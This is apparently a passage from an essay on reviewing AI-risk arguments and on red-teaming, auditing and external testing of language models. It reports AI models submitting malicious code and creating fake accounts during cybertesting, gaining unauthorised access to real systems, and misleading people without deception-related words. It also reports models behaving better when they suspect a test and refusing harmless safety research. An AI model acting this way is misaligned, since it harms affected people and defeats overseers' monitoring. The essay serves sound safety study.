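The twelve reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares, who used a shorter version of the argument).

### Objections to the premises

Carlsmith had told readers he was least sure about the third premise, which he found hard to think about, and the last, which he hadn't thought much about. Reviewers disagreed with him on both, but often for reasons he had already mentioned. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to train systems not to seek power, a possibility Carlsmith had also raised. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the last premise a probability of only 50%, because the values of AI systems that took over might be only slightly wrong, or even better than human values. Carlsmith had considered some reasons for such optimism, but gave the premise 95%.

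Carlsmith admitted that his premises were imprecise, but thought "permanent human disempowerment" was less ambiguous. Garfinkel, in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, said this idea most needed clarifying. He asked whether humans would count as disempowered if software copies of human brains took over the economy. Carlsmith replied that some versions of this would be borderline.

Garfinkel also strengthened a doubt that Carlsmith had raised. Carlsmith had noted that collections of specialised systems might do the work without anyone needing an AI that plans. Garfinkel pointed out that such a collection might itself act as a planner, with the danger coming from how its parts interact. In that case, much of the report's discussion of how training shapes a single model's aims would matter less. Carlsmith called this "important and useful".

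Another objection concerned the instrumental convergence hypothesis, which holds that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek it. Garfinkel found this the least convincing part of the report, and Thorstad wanted more argument for it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* later challenged mathematical work on the hypothesis, including a 2015 model that Soares had helped to develop. The hypothesis has no probability of its own, so the six estimates don't show how much depends on it.

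### Objections to the division into steps

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, objected to multiplying six probabilities at all. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability of about 50%. With n steps, the result is then

(1/2)^n

or about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, so Soares worried that it reflected the number of steps more than the evidence.

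Carlsmith had already warned that adding premises tends to lower the final probability, and that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true. His appendix therefore includes a three-premise version, which also gives about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). It restates the argument as a case for survival, in which humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any one premise is false.

Soares thought the shorter version helped a little but the restatement didn't. If each of six premises has a 50% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 63 in 64, so giving each premise even odds now makes survival look almost certain. He suggested also listing things that must all go *right*, such as having 20 years to prepare, facing a fairly easy technical problem and having a careful research culture. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.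 Carlsmith found the comparison helpful but replied that humanity might survive even if not all three went right.

This warning can't count as an objection that Carlsmith anticipated alone, because his list of doubts, like Darwin's list of difficulties, owed something to real critics. His report cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, on the problem, and thanks Yudkowsky, Soares and Garfinkel for comments on earlier stages of the work. Soares suspected that Carlsmith wrote the appendix in response to criticism that he and his colleagues had made of a draft.

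The reviewers' numbers partly support Soares. His estimate was 77% with three steps and 69% with six. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44%, but put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' median figures for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, and their overall estimate was 1%, though a product of medians needn't equal the median of individual estimates.

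But the number of steps can't explain most of the disagreement. Garfinkel and Soares used the same six premises and reached estimates that differ by a factor of about 170. They disagreed about how quickly AI will improve and how competently governments and companies will respond. For example, Soares expected that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so the fourth and fifth premises would tend to be true together. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he was considering changing his estimate for the fifth. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%, though he doesn't say whether the reviews were the reason.

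How broadly an author defines a risk also affects the estimate. A public commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* pointed out that a narrow definition of catastrophe from misaligned AI moves some dangers into other categories and may give readers a false sense of security. Carlsmith deliberately left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, and an anonymous reviewer thought this neglected how closely misuse and misalignment might be connected.

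Being outsiders didn't limit Carlsmith's reviewers much, because his argument didn't rest on secret test results and he answered many of their comments point by point. Their independence is less certain, since some had commented on his drafts and Carlsmith warned that he mostly discussed AI risk with people who already worried about it. The superforecasters were probably more distant from his circle, but their written arguments didn't persuade him much, so he moved only somewhat towards their lower estimate. He thought much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, and counting matching objections can't measure those differences.

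## Testing model behaviour in-house, automatically and by outsiders

Someone who criticises a model's behaviour can often demonstrate the failure, whereas reviewers can argue for years about whether an objection to a safety argument is sound. Suppose the minibus app includes a chatbot, and a tester objects that it sends passengers to a stop that closed in March. The tester can hand over the conversation, and the planner can check it against the timetable and ask the chatbot the same question.

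This makes precision easier to establish, but not coverage, because a demonstrated failure doesn't show how many other failures remain undiscovered. A model's answers also vary, so reproducing a failure may take many attempts. If the chatbot gives the wrong stop in 2% of conversations, a planner who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may conclude that the tester made a mistake.

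Counting failures, like counting objections, requires a matching rule. Depending on the rule, a thousand differently worded questions that all lead to the closed stop could count as a thousand failures or as one.

### The automated loop

In automated red-teaming, a program, usually a language model, proposes a test and runs it on the target model. A grader, often another language model, scores the result. The program then varies the tests that worked best and repeats the process.

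The loop can lose variety at every step. People's starting instructions and the program's training both limit what it proposes. Varying the successful tests narrows the search further, because once questions about closed stops produce errors, the questions that follow will also be about closed stops. The grader counts only failures it can detect. If it checks for wrong stops and rude language, it will pass a polite and accurate answer that sends a nurse home through an unlit park.

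*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, describes an early automated test in which one model wrote questions for a chatbot and a program that detects offensive text graded the replies. The chatbot gave tens of thousands of offensive replies. When the researchers rewarded the question-writer for provoking such replies, it succeeded more often, but its questions became less varied. In the most extreme version, over three-quarters of them contained the same word.

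Human testers also repeat themselves. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 people make almost 39,000 attempts to get harmful responses from language models. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts. Reviewers who checked a sample of the attempts often disagreed about which had succeeded, so even a demonstrated failure can depend on someone's judgement.

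*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla and colleagues, 2025) compared people and programs on 30 security challenges. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Programs did best on challenges that suited systematic search, while people were sometimes much faster on ones that needed a creative idea. Only about 5% of participants used automation, and they may have been more skilled to begin with. Each challenge had a fixed goal, so the study doesn't show whether people or programs would find more failures that nobody was looking for.

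OpenAI's 2024 paper on its external red-teaming gives an example of such a discovery. Testers found that the voice version of GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. A grader that read only the words would have missed this. Once people have found a failure, though, a program can easily test for it again. OpenAI (2025) describes automated tests that replay conversations in which human testers made its models break their instructions.

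### Two companies exchange tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models to allow the tests.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were worse than OpenAI's own reasoning models at resisting attempts to get around their safety training. In factual tests without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made few errors but also gave fewer correct answers.

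Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was the most robust and that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

It is unclear how much of this was new to the models' owners. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified "generally align with our own active research priorities", and that it had already seen similar strengths in its reasoning models. It hadn't published a list of known failures before the exchange, so nobody can calculate what share of Anthropic's findings it already knew about, and hindsight may have made some of them seem familiar. OpenAI credited Anthropic with testing areas outside its usual priorities, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, but described those results mainly as confirmation that its models behaved well there.

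OpenAI noticed that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even while misleading someone. This bears on Anthropic's later argument that a deceptive motive in Opus 4 would almost certainly show up in its written reasoning or elsewhere. In the examples OpenAI printed, a careful reader could still tell what Opus 4 was doing, since it wrote of minimising any "direct admission", but a monitor that searched for words like "lie" might have missed it.

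The exchange also shows why a rival's tests can miss failures. Suppose models A and B each fail one request in ten, independently. If testers collect the requests that A fails and replay them on B, B will fail only about a tenth of them and look much safer than A. The tests will also leave out most of the requests that B fails. OpenAI warned of this problem with its replayed conversations, on which the Claude models did slightly better than o3.

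The effect isn't always visible. OpenAI had used its own smaller reasoning models to develop most of its scheming tests, yet the two companies' models got similar results. In another test, a model played a maths tutor who mustn't give away the answer. The two best models, o3 and Sonnet 4, gave in to different kinds of request, so a test set built from either model's failures would have missed many of the other's.

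### One model, several testers

Some developers list outside findings separately in a system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, includes results from several groups:

| Tester | What it tested | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 2,600 automated investigations, reports from staff and other tests | Better than Opus 4.7 on most measures; sometimes reasons about how its work will be graded |
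| AISI | Whether the model sabotages safety research at a simulated AI company | No sabotage on its own initiative; partly refused 14.1% of harmless research tasks |
| Meridian Labs and AISI | 346 public scenarios, also run on other companies' models | One clear case of seriously concerning behaviour, on another AI's instructions |
| Andon Labs | Running a simulated retail business | Some unexpected failures of ability, but no clear misconduct |

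The outsiders' findings mostly agree with Anthropic's, which could mean there was little left to find or that the groups looked in similar ways. Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, used Petri, a testing program that Anthropic originally released. But three models from different companies scored each test conversation, which makes it less likely that one model's preferences decided the results.

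Outsiders can also choose a different question. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed no cases, but two Claude models often refused to help with the research. A test that counted only sabotage would have given those two models a perfect score. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5, so they had less chance of noticing a hidden motive in GPT-5.

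Insiders are better placed than outsiders to find the causes of a model's behaviour. After Opus 4.7 misbehaved in Andon Labs' simulated business, Anthropic discovered that training meant to improve business skills had contributed to the model's dishonesty. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which behaved better but fell for more scams. Andon Labs could observe both changes but could not have traced them to the training.

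### Failures found on the way to something else

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well models could break into simulated computer networks. The models had internet access, and their developers' safeguards against hacking were turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a person rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm.

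The 19 unauthorised events occurred in tests that AISI had designed to measure hacking ability, not to look for this kind of failure. OpenAI learned from AISI that two of the events involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic and AISI then investigated separately and published their conclusions on the same day in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The repeatable failure had established what the model did, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

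Anthropic had meanwhile searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts for similar incidents. The automated search, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

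The first search therefore found three of the four incidents now known. It missed the fourth because the program wasn't run on that transcript. METR didn't find the incident either, but preparing material for an outsider led staff to check what they had included. METR's questions about training had prompted a similar check the year before.

Outside testers need access to a model to find anything. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. METR did test Mythos 5.1, and according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, METR's findings on automated AI research were consistent with the company's own. The next system card, for Mythos 5.2, again had a section on AISI's tests, as shown by the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable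 and Mythos 5.2*.

### Planted faults

With real models, nobody knows how many failures the testers missed. Researchers can get around this by planting faults and counting how many the testers find. If testers find eight of ten planted faults and also 12 that nobody planted, they have probably found about 80% of the unplanted ones too:

estimated total of unplanted faults = 12 / 0.8 = 15

About three would remain. The estimate is reliable only if planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, and Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report that realistic planted faults are difficult to make.

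In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a reduced version of the audit Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless ones for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

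| Auditor | Saboteurs identified | Harmless models wrongly identified as saboteurs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated agent alone | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Human working with the agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The agent had found evidence against all three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report left out the evidence against two of the models, much as the planner's worry about flat phones was in the notes but not the summary. The evidence also made no clear difference to those two models' average scores. A few bad transcripts barely change an average. If five transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.02. Bowman caught these two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

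Three models are too few to estimate a detection rate well. A method that catches 80% of saboteurs would catch all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and one that catches only 40% would still do so about 6% of the time. The agent's result of one in three is just as uncertain.

The task was also easier than a real audit in some ways. Bowman knew that some of the models might be saboteurs, and the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide it. They also misbehaved in some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. The task was harder in another way because even the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Sonnet 4.5. They expect it to be much harder to catch models that do slightly poor work in ways that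 look like honest mistakes.

### When the model suspects a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in tests roughly as it does in use. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

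A model can consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic's in-house audit used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts in which the suspicion influenced a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that this share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimated how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

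In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line saying that the task measured their behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. Peralice calls the work tentative, and models may react differently to an explicit notice than to their own suspicion that they are being tested.

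Suspecting that a scenario isn't real can also make a model behave worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on AI training, describes research at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or hacking game. This could be relevant to the four incidents in Anthropic's records, because Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation. A model that believes a test isn't real may be more reckless in it than in use, or more careful.

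A model that behaves well only in tests is more dangerous. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real sessions but never when it detects a test, and it detects 96% of tests. Testers will then see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of their runs, whether they work for the developer or for a government. If both groups run a few hundred tests and find nothing, their results will look like independent confirmation, although both have missed the same failure for the same reason.

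More realistic tests may help. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It easily recognised fully simulated conversations but had more trouble with tests that continued real sessions from inside the company and used working software tools. AISI found that the model could tell real sessions from artificial copies of the same tasks 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unless developers share their real sessions, outside testers have far fewer to build on. Tests that continue real sessions also start from situations that have already come up, and some of the worst failures may occur only in new ones.
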